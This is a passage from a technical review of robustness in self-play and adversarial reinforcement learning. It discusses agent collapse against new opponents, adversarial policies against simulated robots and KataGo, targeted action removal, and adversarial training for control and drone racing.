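After 8,000 episodes, pink won 73.5% of its games against a randomly moving opponent that it had never met in training. After 12,000 episodes, it won only 21.6%. Over the same period, its win rate against green stayed near 50% because both agents were changing together and neither gained an advantage. The decline was therefore not visible in the self-play results alone.

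The two narrow specialists cannot have been at a Nash equilibrium of the win-loss game, although the study describes the outcome that way. That game is symmetric and zero-sum, so an equilibrium policy would at least break even on average against any opponent, including one that moves at random. An agent that loses nearly 80% of its games against a random opponent is far from equilibrium. The pair may have been close to an equilibrium of the training rewards, which were also given for tiles and locks and were not zero-sum, but then the minimax guarantee would not have applied.

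The remedy was to replace green with a random player in 20% of the training episodes. Ten agents trained this way won an average of 77.1% of their games against the random player, with individual results between 55.7% and 93.9%.

The collapse to 21.6% comes from a single training run, so we do not know how often it would happen. The agents trained with the remedy played roughly 2,400 of their 12,000 episodes against the same random player that was later used to test them. Their good scores show that they did not forget how to beat a random player, but we do not know how they would do against a competent opponent they had not faced before. The experiment covered only one learning algorithm and one small game without chance events.

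Including random opponents in training did not always work, either. Another run included them but did not scale the network's inputs to a common range. In that run, pink was winning 97 to 100% of its recent training games by episode 8,400, but it later won 12.6% of its games against the random player. A high win rate in training was therefore as misleading as a level one.

### When the opponent adapts to new rules

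The random player in that game was a new opponent, but the rules stayed the same. *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Kujur, 2026) tests changes to the rules. One of its games is Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards in which each player puts in one chip before the deal. Halfway through each run, one player lost the ability to bet. Calling a bet counts as betting, so this player could only check and then fold if the other player bet.

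A near-equilibrium policy, frozen before the change, had been losing 0.060 chips per hand, close to the value of the game for that seat. After the change, it lost 0.221 per hand against an opponent that was also frozen. In self-play, where the opponent kept learning, the loss rose from 0.041 to 0.926 because the opponent learned to bet on every hand and collect the other player's chip. The average loss was less than a full chip only because the learning algorithm still made the opponent act at random 15% of the time.

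In a control run against a frozen equilibrium opponent, the restricted player lost 0.228, so the opponent's adaptation accounts for about 0.70 of the 0.926. Kujur calls this co-adaptation, but only the opponent adapted, because the restricted player had no decisions left to make. No policy could have reduced its loss, so in the terms used earlier for splitting a drop in performance, the loss was entirely due to a harder game.

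The experiment does show that a test with frozen opponents can badly underestimate the effect of a change. The loss measured against frozen opponents was about a quarter of the eventual loss. In Aquaticus, a jammed rudder might hurt a boat's results only a little in its next match, but much more once the other team noticed that the boat could not turn left.

A smaller restriction did much less harm. When the player lost only its opening bet and could still choose whether to call, its loss in self-play rose from 0.041 to 0.065. In several other small games and with six learning algorithms, Kujur also found that the severe losses came when a player had no meaningful choice left. Opponents drawn from a population did less damage than a single opponent in self-play, with a loss of 0.275 for a population of 3 policies, 0.418 for 5 and 0.598 for 15. Kujur writes that larger populations reduced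 the loss, but in these figures the loss increases with population size. The trend is uncertain because the result for five policies comes from only three runs.

### Forgetting and going round in circles

An agent can also lose skills it once had. Training keeps changing the same network parameters, so an update that helps against the current opponent may erase what the network had learned about an earlier one. This forgetting can happen even when the training partner has no unusual habits. If red stops attacking along the left boundary for long enough, blue may lose its defence there, and a new opponent that tries that route will succeed.

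Keeping past versions of the agent in the training pool counteracts forgetting, but *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that sampling them all equally wastes many games on opponents that are much too weak. Favouring opponents that the learner seldom beats solves this, but some of them may be too strong to learn from. Another rule favours evenly matched opponents by giving each one the weight $x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the learner's win rate against it. An opponent that the learner beats half the time has a weight of 0.25, one that it beats 90% of the time has 0.09, and one that it never beats has 0.

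The drone study trained agents against the newest opponent in half of the episodes and against a pool that favoured hard opponents in the other half. It froze a new copy of a policy only after the policy had done well enough against the whole opposing pool, so an agent that had forgotten an old tactic could not advance by beating only the latest opponent. The badminton agents of *ShuttleArena* first trained mainly against recent versions of themselves, and their progress levelled off after about 3 million steps. The researchers suspected that the agents had overfitted to a narrow style of play, so the second training stage relied mostly on older checkpoints.

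A different problem arises when strategies beat one another in a circle, which game theorists call a non-transitive relation. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to a player who always plays rock is to always play paper. The best response to paper is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock. Each new policy beats the previous one in every round, so the agent appears to improve, but after three changes it is back where it started. Even an agent with a perfect memory would go through this cycle if it trained only against its latest version, because no single action beats all the others.

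*Digital Red Queen* (2026) looked for these circles in Core War, a game in which small programs try to disable each other inside a simulated computer. A language model repeatedly wrote new programs to defeat earlier ones, and the researchers counted trios in which program A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. When each new program had to compete against as many as ten predecessors instead of only the latest, the number of trios fell by 77%. The competitors were programs revised by a language model, not neural-network policies, but the effect of a longer history fits the rock-paper-scissors example. Against an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors, no action earns more than any other, so an agent has no reason to keep switching.

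### States that training never visits

Co-adaptation, forgetting and circular strategies explain why an agent can struggle against a new opponent. A change in physics or maps can also put the agent in situations it didn't encounter in training. Two skilled teams that play each other thousands of times reach only a small share of the possible positions. In the rest, the network extrapolates, and no reward has ever corrected its output.

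A minimax policy's guarantee against every opponent gives little protection against changes in the environment, partly because the policy only needs sensible actions in positions that an opponent could force under the original rules. Suppose that a boat in still water can never end up in the corner with its back to the field, because its own steering always prevents this. Its policy could do something absurd in that corner and still be a perfect minimax policy. With a strong current, the boat may end up there in its first match.

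The same gap can appear under unchanged rules if training has not reached a minimax policy. Opponents trained to defeat a frozen agent often look for positions that its training did not cover. An ordinary opponent can also accidentally reach them by playing worse than any of the agent's training partners.

### When self-play is the better teacher

Other forms of training can be narrower than self-play. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* compared three kinds of training opponents in a four-player card game won by the first player to get rid of thirteen cards. The agent trained against copies of its current policy, against a mixture that included saved checkpoints, or only against "Smart", a program with hand-written rules. The researcher then tested each agent in 1,000 games against three copies of a scripted opponent. An agent with no advantage would win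 25% of these games.

| Training opponents (PPO) | Wins against Random | Wins against Greedy | Wins against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Including checkpoints | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Training against the current policy gave the best results in every column, and did so again with a second learning algorithm. The resulting agent even beat Smart more often than the agent trained only against Smart did. The proposed explanation is that Smart always makes the same choice in the same position, so games against it reach only a limited set of situations. Copies of the learner would expose it to more varied play at a suitable level.

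The evidence for this ranking is modest. Each result comes from one training run, and with 1,000 test games, the 2.9-point gap between the current policy and the checkpoints in the last column could be due to chance. The training runs were also short enough for a laptop, and according to the study, checkpoints might help more in longer runs.

In this comparison, the current-policy agent also had more decisions to learn from. It controlled all four seats and learned from each, whereas the agent trained against Smart controlled and learned from only one. Over the same number of games, the agent trained against Smart therefore saw roughly a quarter as many decisions, which may explain some of its disadvantage regardless of its opponent's quality. A fairer test would give every agent the same number of decisions.

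Even so, the Big 2 agent easily beat random players after self-play, while the one in *Territory Paint Wars* ended up losing to them. Randomness in the game may explain part of the difference. Each game of Big 2 begins with a fresh deal, which forces the players into new situations, whereas the painting game always starts from the same two positions and involves no luck. The Big 2 agent also used one network for all four seats, so it had no separate opponent with which to co-adapt. No experiment has yet varied these features one at a time. Scoring well against random players also does not establish a minimax guarantee, which in this form does not extend to four-player games.

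Work on language-model agents is similarly divided. *MARSHAL* (2025) trained language models on strategy games and found that those trained against fixed expert opponents did worse than self-play agents on games outside their training. *PillagerBench* (2025), a test of competing teams in the video game Minecraft, found that self-play could help or harm the same agent. In one scenario, where a team's success depended little on what its rivals did, self-play made the agent more efficient, and this could carry over to other opponents. In another, the agent became so specialised that it performed much worse when switched to a built-in opponent with a different strategy. The researchers tested each saved version for only one episode per opponent, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Capture the flag is probably closer to the second scenario, since the success of a route to the flag depends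 on how the defender responds.

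## What do deliberate searches for failures find that ordinary tests miss?

In an ordinary test, researchers choose opponents or environmental changes at random, or use whatever is available, and report the agent's average return. In a deliberate search, they use the results of earlier trials to choose the next one, looking for the opponent or change that lowers the agent's return the most.

An agent's average result can be much better than its worst when a failure takes several steps to produce. Suppose a red boat chooses among four manoeuvres ten times in a row, and only one sequence of ten lures the blue defender away from its flag. Random moves would produce that sequence about once in a million attempts. But if the defender drifts slightly further with each correct manoeuvre, a searcher can try the four options at each step, keep the one that works best and find the whole sequence in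 at most 40 trials. Without that drift, the searcher couldn't tell which option was best at each step. The exploiter that never beat the more heavily trained version of AlphaZero may have had this problem.

### Adversarial policies

An adversarial policy, like the exploiters described earlier, is an opponent trained to make one fixed agent fail. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the idea in *Adversarial Policies*, using games between simulated robots. Their victims were agents that another group had trained for 680 to 1,360 million time steps through self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained an attacker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. The attacker could play unlimited games against the victim but had no access to the parameters of the victim's network. It had the same kind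 of body as a normal opponent, and its reward depended only on the result of each game.

In one game, a humanoid robot tries to run past another and cross a finish line. The opponent that had trained with the runner stopped it in 47% of games, while the attacker stopped it in 86%. The attacker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers kept the runner from seeing its opponent by replacing the opponent's position in the runner's observations with a fixed value typical of the start of a game.

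| Opponent | Opponent's wins when the runner can see it | Opponent's wins when the runner cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | About 1% |

Blinding the runner made it worse against a normal opponent but almost unbeatable against the attacker. The attacker's posture therefore harmed the runner through what the runner observed. Nobody had tampered with the runner's sensors, and its observations of the attacker were accurate.

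To check whether any strange opponent would have this effect, Gleave and colleagues also tested one that moved at random and one that did not move at all. Both won less than 1% of games against the runner. Tests using only normal, random and motionless opponents would therefore have given no reason to suspect the weakness. The same two opponents won 30 to 50% of games in a penalty shoot-out, but there they played as the goalkeeper, who wins whenever the kicker misses.

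The researchers then recorded the activations of the victims' networks, which are the outputs of their internal units, during play against a normal opponent. They fitted a statistical model to these activations and used it to calculate how probable the activations in other games were. Activations were least probable in games against the attacker, which fits the explanation that the attacker leads the victim into situations that training never covered. However, activations against the random opponent were only slightly more probable, and that opponent almost never beat the runner. Unfamiliarity alone is therefore not enough to make the policy fail, and the attacker also had to find situations that the runner handled badly.

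The attack was weaker in simulated sumo, where a robot that falls over loses. The attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it, but against two others the attacker won only 62% and 45% of matches, less than the best normal opponents did. These figures may also overstate the victims' weakness, because the victims had trained under a more lenient rule. In the original game, a robot that fell before its opponent touched it got a draw, but Gleave and colleagues counted this as a loss.

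The sumo attacker did much worse when the robots were four-legged instead of humanoid. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an attacker has more power when it controls more of what the victim observes. A humanoid's joint positions take 24 numbers to describe, while a four-legged robot's take 15. But a four-legged robot is presumably also harder to topple, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

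Further training against the attacker repaired the runner's original fault, cutting the attacker's win rate from almost 90% to about 10%. But a runner trained only against the attacker lost its ability to play the normal opponent, and one trained against both still lost to the normal opponent in 57% of games, more often than before. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the repaired runners, the new attackers won at least as often as the first one had, this time by lying where the runner would trip over them. The repair had apparently removed the falls without contact and left a more ordinary physical weakness. The researchers took this as a sign that further rounds of attack and retraining might help.

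### A superhuman Go program

The robots were not especially skilled, so a much stronger agent might not have had the same weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned by self-play and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits per move, and the researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits.

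Training the researchers' first attacker took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then added a rule that prevented such passes, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

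The researchers trained another attacker against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's computing power. It won 97.3% of games against the ordinary program at 4,096 visits. The attacker lets KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures all of it. KataGo usually rates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Several simple handwritten attacks did not work well against the patched program.

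The attacker is a poor player. It loses to human amateurs, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. Someone looking for strong opponents to test KataGo against would not have chosen it.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked these newer networks and also tried their own defence, in which an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues and with figures from two of the project's web pages, *Beyond the Board* and *Iterated adversarial training*.

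| KataGo network | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on attack positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, trained on attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
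| After nine rounds, against a new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, against the new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

Each defence worked well against the attackers it was designed for but failed against an attacker trained afterwards. The win rates also depend on how good the attacker is. The May 2024 network had trained on more attack positions than the December 2023 network, but it lost more often at 65,536 visits because it faced a newer attacker.

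The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* reports that the new attackers needed more computing power than attackers of an undefended KataGo. Extra search can also make a large difference. The last attacker in the table won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. The variations differ only slightly to a human player, and a novice can quickly learn to defend against all of them, but the networks did not generalise from one to the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated fault in the December 2023 network, which gave away two stones for no reason and so lost 91% of games at 512 visits.

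Tseng and colleagues tested whether the weakness came from convolutional networks, which process the board in small overlapping patches and were used in all the affected programs. They trained a Go program with a different design, a transformer. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, another of the project's pages, it played just below superhuman level at 32,768 visits, and the ring attack beat it too. The researchers now suspect self-play, because an agent that meets only opponents that play as it does has little incentive to explore the positions this attack creates. They reached this view by elimination, but the programs share other features that could be responsible, such as the way they search.

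The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024. The experiments show that three plausible defences had failed by then, but not how well networks released since would do.

### Choosing which actions to remove

A search can also look for harmful changes in the environment. In the Kuhn poker experiment described earlier, a player could not bet at any point in the game. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) lets a learned adversary choose which action a player loses at each decision point, always leaving at least one. The player first trains normally. The adversary then adjusts its choices after every 500 games, while the player and its opponent keep learning through self-play.

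Kujur tested this on Leduc poker and on larger versions with more cards. The table gives the victim's average winnings per hand and two ratios. The first ratio, which the paper uses, divides winnings under targeted removal of actions by winnings under random removal. The second does the same after subtracting what the victim was already losing before any actions were removed.

| Victim's decision points | No removal | Random removal | Targeted removal | Ratio of scores | Ratio of added losses |
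|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 | 4.8 | 5.4 |

Kujur concludes that the adversary's advantage grows with the size of the game, but almost all of the growth occurs between the first two rows, mainly because random removal does less harm in the larger game. Beyond 389 decision points, the ratio of scores barely rises, and the ratio of added losses rises and then falls.

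Targeting matters because decisions differ greatly in importance. If the rest of play stays the same, removing the best action at decision point $h$ costs the victim about

$$\rho(h)\,\big[Q(h,a^*)-Q(h,a')\big]$$

per hand. Here $\rho(h)$ is the probability of reaching $h$, $Q$ is the expected winnings after an action, $a^*$ is the best action and $a'$ is the one the victim has to take instead. A removal that costs two chips in 1% of hands lowers the average by 0.02. One that costs half a chip in 40% of hands lowers it by 0.20. Random removal spends much of its effort on decisions of the first kind.

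A control experiment in the smallest Leduc game supports this explanation. When random and targeted removal each affected about 65 decision points, the victim scored −1.03 under random removal and −2.32 under targeted removal. In a separate comparison, the victim scored −2.30 when the adversary could see its private card and −1.71 when it could not, so the adversary did much of the damage without that information.

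These losses occur mostly because the adversary makes the game harder and the opponent learns to take advantage, not because the victim is brittle. In another test on the same game, a victim's score fell from +0.05 to −0.58 when the removals began only after training. After further self-play under the removals, its score fell to −2.65, and a new agent trained under them from the start did no better, at −2.71.

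Testing one broken component at a time could miss such combinations. Kujur also used a small grid game in which a prey tries to reach a goal before a predator catches it. Removing the move "up" throughout the game barely changed the prey's score (0.71, compared with 0.70 normally), because the prey found other routes. Removing moves at random reduced the score to 0.04, and removing whichever move mattered most at each position reduced it to −0.58. In a resource-collecting game, targeted removal did only about 1.4 times as much damage as random removal, and always removing "up" helped the player.

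The learned adversary did not always find the worst removals, either. In Kuhn poker, with a limit of three decision points and a short training run, it brought the victim down to −0.22, only slightly lower than the −0.19 from random removal. Choosing the three points with the formula above brought the victim down to −0.29.

### A few onions on the counter

A random test sometimes finds most of the failures already. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) used the cooking game Overcooked, with a single policy controlling both cooks as they made and served onion soup. Before the game began, they placed up to three extra onions or dishes on the counters or in the pots, where objects can also end up during normal play. They changed nothing else about the kitchen.

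The attack estimates how much each extra object would reduce the probability of the agent's usual actions, and combines the objects with the largest effects. This requires access to the network's internals. Averaged over six kitchens, self-play agents scored 374 in the unchanged game, 46 with randomly placed objects and 18 with objects chosen by the attack. Random placement therefore lowered the score by 328 points, and the attack lowered it by only 28 more.

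Most of this loss comes from the policy. Agents that later practised in altered kitchens averaged 249 with randomly placed objects, so the game was still quite playable. Training with varied partners gave only limited protection. Agents trained this way averaged 76 with randomly placed objects, but nearly all of their advantage over the self-play agents came from one simple kitchen.

These agents' weakness was easy to find, whereas the robot runner almost always beat random opponents. Random objects that the agents had rarely seen in those places also hurt their performance more than random objects in general. This suggests that the standard starting state, with every counter empty, had made the agents depend on clear counters.

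### Losing positions in football

In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) searched for many different failures instead of the single worst one. They used their method, MADRID, to look for starting positions in a simulated football match from which TiZero, a team of agents trained for 45 days, plays badly.

A position that is hopeless for any team would reveal nothing about TiZero. MADRID therefore compares TiZero with a reference policy $\pi_R$, both playing from the same position $\theta$ against another copy of TiZero, $\pi_T$:

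$$\widetilde{\text{Regret}}(\theta)=V^{\theta}(\pi_R,\pi_T)-V^{\theta}(\pi_T,\pi_T)$$

The value $V$ is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if neither team scores in the first 128 steps. If the reference scores from a position where TiZero concedes, the regret is 2. The estimate is a lower bound on the true regret, because the best possible team might do better than the reference. The references were 48 earlier versions of TiZero and the game's three built-in bots.

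The search divides the pitch into 160 zones and groups positions by the zone the ball is in. For each zone and reference, it keeps the position with the highest regret found so far. It repeatedly picks a stored position, shifts the players and the ball slightly, and stores the new position if its regret is higher.

On randomly generated positions, TiZero did slightly better than the references, with an average regret just below zero, so a random test would have confirmed that it was the strongest team. But in about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal and failed to stop opponents who ran slowly with the ball.

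Some positions may have been stored only because chance inflated their regret estimates. Each estimate averages only four repetitions, and a search that keeps the highest of many noisy estimates tends to keep overestimates. Replaying the stored positions would show how many of the failures are repeatable. The recurring mistakes, such as the offside passes, are harder to attribute to chance.

### Would these failures happen in use?

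Deliberate searches look for failures regardless of how common the conditions are, so their results are not failure rates. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the ring before them. A fault that never appears in normal games may not matter to a player who wants a strong practice partner. MADRID can also place footballers anywhere on the pitch, so some of its positions may never arise after a normal kick-off.

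An opponent can make a rare situation common. Suppose a boat's defence collapses by accident in one match out of 10,000, but an opponent that knows the weakness can cause the collapse in 90% of matches. Even if only 1% of opponents know it, the overall failure rate rises to about 0.9%, roughly 90 times the accidental rate.

Attacks found this way can also work for other players and against other programs. One of Wang's co-authors, an expert Go player, learned the ring attack by studying the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, he then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Other people have since used the attack against several Go programs. Although the original attacker loses to amateurs, it beat two programs it had never practised against in 6.1% and 3.5% of games, without further training.

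Finding a weakness requires a lot of access to the agent. Gleave's attackers trained for 20 million steps against a frozen victim, and Wang's attacker could consult KataGo's network while planning its moves. The two professional testers who practised against the Quake agents had at most 144 games. A capture-the-flag team that keeps its policy private and changes it between events would give its rivals much less access, though they could still exploit a weakness that many agents share.

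Estimates of the risk from environmental changes need to account for how often those changes occur, because wind and misplaced onions, unlike an opponent's actions, are not aimed at an agent's weaknesses. In the kitchen game, ordinary clutter would be enough to cause failures. But an opponent can exploit conditions that it does not control. If a blue boat defends badly in a crosswind, the red team can wait for one before it attacks. To check whether a failure found by placing boats directly on the water is a practical threat, researchers could train a red team that starts from the normal positions and reward it for causing that failure.

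## Does training against an adversary protect an agent from other changes?

When researchers retrained the robot runner and KataGo against an attacker, the agents mostly learned to resist that attacker and lost to the next one. Engineers who train robots hope that practice against an adversary in the simulator will prepare a policy for broader changes, such as a heavier load, a slippery floor or an unfamiliar rival. The experiments somewhat support this hope for changes in physics that resemble what the adversary did during training, and support it much less for other changes.

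### An adversary that pushes

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, start from the idea that a simulator's errors act like extra forces. Newton's second law shows why this works for mass. Suppose a boat has mass $m$ in the simulator and $m+\Delta m$ on the water, and its motor exerts a force $F$. Its acceleration $a$ on the water then satisfies

$$(m+\Delta m)\,a=F\qquad\text{or, equivalently,}\qquad m\,a=F-\Delta m\,a$$

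The heavier boat therefore moves exactly as the lighter one would if a force of $\Delta m\,a$ pushed it backwards. For a boat that is 10 kilograms heavier than its model and accelerates at 0.5 metres per second squared, this force is 5 newtons. An adversary that can push the simulated hull that hard can give the agent practice with the heavier boat, although the simulated mass never changes.

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) turns the worst-case problem introduced earlier into a game between two learners. The adversary's policy $\nu$ chooses a disturbance $b$ at each step, and training aims to find the agent policy $\pi$ that maximizes $\min_{\nu}J(\pi,\nu)$, the agent's return against the most harmful adversary.

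*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) describes training an agent and an adversary in turns. First, PPO updates the agent to raise its reward while the adversary stays fixed. Then the agent stays fixed while the adversary is updated, with a reward equal to the agent's multiplied by −1. These two steps repeat.

The adversary's powers vary between versions. Besides pushing the simulated body, it may add noise to the agent's actions or periodically take over the controls, according to *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023). These powers determine what the training can guarantee. Suppose that a changed environment has dynamics $P'$, and that some permitted adversary $\nu'$ could have reproduced them in the simulator:

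$$P'(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \nu'(b\mid s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b)$$

The agent's return in the changed environment is then $J(\pi,\nu')$, which cannot be lower than the worst case in the simulator, $\min_\nu J(\pi,\nu)$. This lower bound holds for every environment that the adversary could have imitated, even if it never did so during training. It may not hold for other environments.

The floor also depends on knowing the true worst case, which training may not find. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) notes that an equilibrium between two neural networks can be prohibitively hard to find. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) recounts that RARL can become unstable even in linear systems with quadratic costs, which are among the simplest problems in control theory.

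One cause of instability is an adversary that learns faster than the agent and produces overly aggressive disturbances. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) proposes to judge the damage relative to the effort, with the ratio

$$\frac{\sum_t c_t}{\sum_t\lVert w_t\rVert^2}$$

where $c_t$ is the cost to the agent at step $t$ and $w_t$ is the disturbance. A single push of size 2 that causes a cost of 12 has a ratio of 3. If a push of size 4 causes a cost of 24, its ratio is only 1.5, so the adversary gains nothing by pushing harder unless the damage grows faster than the square of the push.

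The designer also has to choose well which disturbances the adversary may cause. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) criticises earlier methods for assuming that these disturbances already match what the agent will meet in use.

### Heavier bodies and slippery floors

Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman (2022), in *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the method on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They trained one group of agents without an adversary and a second group against three adversaries, one picked at random for each episode. The adversaries added limited perturbations to the runner's commands. In a third group, the adversaries were white-box: they could also observe the agent's intended actions and some of the activations inside its network.

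There is good reason to expect white-box adversaries to help. In the boat example, the force that imitates extra mass depends on the acceleration, which depends on the agent's action. An adversary that acts at the same moment without seeing that action can only guess the right force.

In the final version of the study, Casper and colleagues trained 50 agents of each kind and kept the 25 that performed best in the unchanged environment. They then removed the adversaries and tested these agents under 64 combinations of eight masses and eight friction levels. Both adversarially trained groups coped better than agents that had trained alone, in line with the results of Pinto and colleagues. For the white-box group, the one-sided p-value was 0.036, which means that a lead at least this large would occur in 3.6% of experiments if the training made no difference. Training against white-box adversaries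 gave no clear advantage over training against ordinary ones. All three groups performed about equally well in the unchanged environment.

An earlier version of the study used a different learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, and also tested Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The table gives the average reward over the same kind of mass and friction tests.

| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
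|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 902 | 673 |
| Ordinary adversaries | 914 | 645 |
| White-box adversaries | 1,019 | 716 |

Ordinary adversaries improved the average by about 1% for one robot and lowered it by 4% for the other. White-box adversaries did best on both robots, but only their lead over ordinary adversaries on Hopper was statistically convincing. RARL's benefit under changed physics therefore seems real in some set-ups, but small enough that changing the algorithm can remove it.

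Their extra information did make the white-box adversaries stronger attackers in a separate experiment with a football game, so training against a stronger attacker evidently does not always help an agent more.

### Racing against a rival

Training against an opponent may help a drone-racing policy transfer to real hardware, even though an opponent can block the drone's way but cannot change its mass or weaken its motors. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) compares four combinations of reward and training partner for training small drones to fly through a series of gates.

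The dense reward gave the drone credit at every step for how much closer it had moved to the next gate. The sparse reward gave 10 for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind the opponent and 50 for completing a lap first, with penalties for crashes and abrupt commands. With each reward, some drones trained alone and others trained against a second learner. The dense reward for two drones also included a bonus for overtaking.

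Pasumarti and colleagues compared average speeds in simulation and reality for two of the four policies. The gap was 0.76 metres per second for the drone that trained alone with the dense reward and 0.43 for the one that trained against an opponent with the sparse reward. They report a 44.7% reduction, though the rounded speeds give about 43%. The drone that trained against an opponent also crashed less in reality. The simulator, hardware and random variation of the physics were the same for both policies.

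| | Trained alone | Trained against a learner |
|---|---|---|
| Dense reward | Gap of 0.76 m/s | Transferred poorly; gap not reported |
| Sparse reward | Gap not reported | Gap of 0.43 m/s |

The two measured policies differ in both reward and competition, so comparing them doesn't show that competition alone caused the smaller gap. The dense-reward policy that trained against an opponent transferred poorly, which suggests that competition isn't enough for good transfer. Measuring the gap for the drone that trained alone with the sparse reward would show how much of the improvement came from the reward.

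The simulated races separate the effects of the reward and competition more clearly. On a figure-of-eight track with obstacles, the drone that trained alone with the sparse reward completed 98% of its runs, while the one that trained alone with the dense reward completed none. The dense reward penalises every move away from the next gate, even one needed to get around an obstacle. The drone that trained with the dense reward against an opponent also failed on this track. On a harder track with obstacles, neither drone that had trained alone completed any runs, and only the combination of sparse reward and competition worked.

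Competition also changes what the sparse reward encourages. A drone flying alone presumably always counts as leading, so apart from discounting, it collects the full reward for each gate at any speed. This would explain why, without obstacles, it averaged 3.57 metres per second on the figure-of-eight track, compared with 4.07 for the dense policy. With an opponent, the same reward encourages speed. The comparison therefore reflects both competition and the stronger incentive to fly fast.

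The competitive policy transferred smoothly to hardware, but its results against new opponents varied widely. In simulation on the figure-of-eight track, it won all 50 races against the dense policy that had trained alone, but only 62% against the sparse policy that had trained alone and 66% against the dense policy that had trained with an opponent. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute many of the failures to collisions with opponents or to their erratic flying, which the competitive policy had not encountered in training.

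In reality, it drew all three races against that last policy, which was the weakest of the four and consistently lost to the others. It crashed twice while clearly ahead and once when both drones rushed for the central gate at the start. Its strong results against better opponents did not predict these crashes. However, three races are too few to estimate a crash rate, because three draws in a row would happen one time in eight even if only half of such races ended in a draw.

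### Protection against the wrong disturbance

Agents trained against adversarially altered observations provide more direct evidence that protection can be narrow. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari agents trained with one of two such methods, SA-DDQN and RADIAL. Both methods encourage the network to keep choosing the same action when an adversary alters the screen within a small limit. Korkmaz compared these agents with ordinarily trained ones under changes that can be made without knowledge of the agent, such as blurring, a slight rotation, compression artefacts or a new brightness.

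The new brightness of a pixel is $\alpha s+\beta$, where $s$ is its old value, $\alpha$ changes the contrast and $\beta$ lightens the whole picture. Korkmaz measured the damage as

$$\mathcal I=\frac{\text{score}_{\text{clean}}-\text{score}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{score}_{\text{clean}}-\text{score}_{\min}}$$

where $\text{score}_{\min}$ is the lowest possible score in the game. A value of 0 means no loss, and 1 means total collapse. With $\beta$ between 3.1 and 20, the damage was close to 1 for an adversarially trained agent and negligible for the ordinary one. Across a range of strengths, ordinary agents also withstood rotation, contrast changes and compression artefacts better.

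Korkmaz's explanation is that the adversary mostly alters fine detail, where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, while a change of brightness affects the whole picture evenly. Training that concentrates on fine detail seems to make the network more sensitive to these even changes. The usual limit on how much the adversary may change each pixel also excludes many changes that a person would hardly notice. If the limit is 1, for example, the adversary can never lighten the whole picture by 20.

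One form of adversarial training did protect against blurring in the game BankHeist, where damage was 0.98 for the ordinary agent and only 0.003 for the SA-DDQN agent. The RADIAL agent did no better than the ordinary one. Most other comparisons at fixed strengths in BankHeist and Pong show damage above 0.9 for all three agents. Korkmaz had used these strengths in tests that nearly destroyed the ordinary agents' performance, so no method could do much worse.

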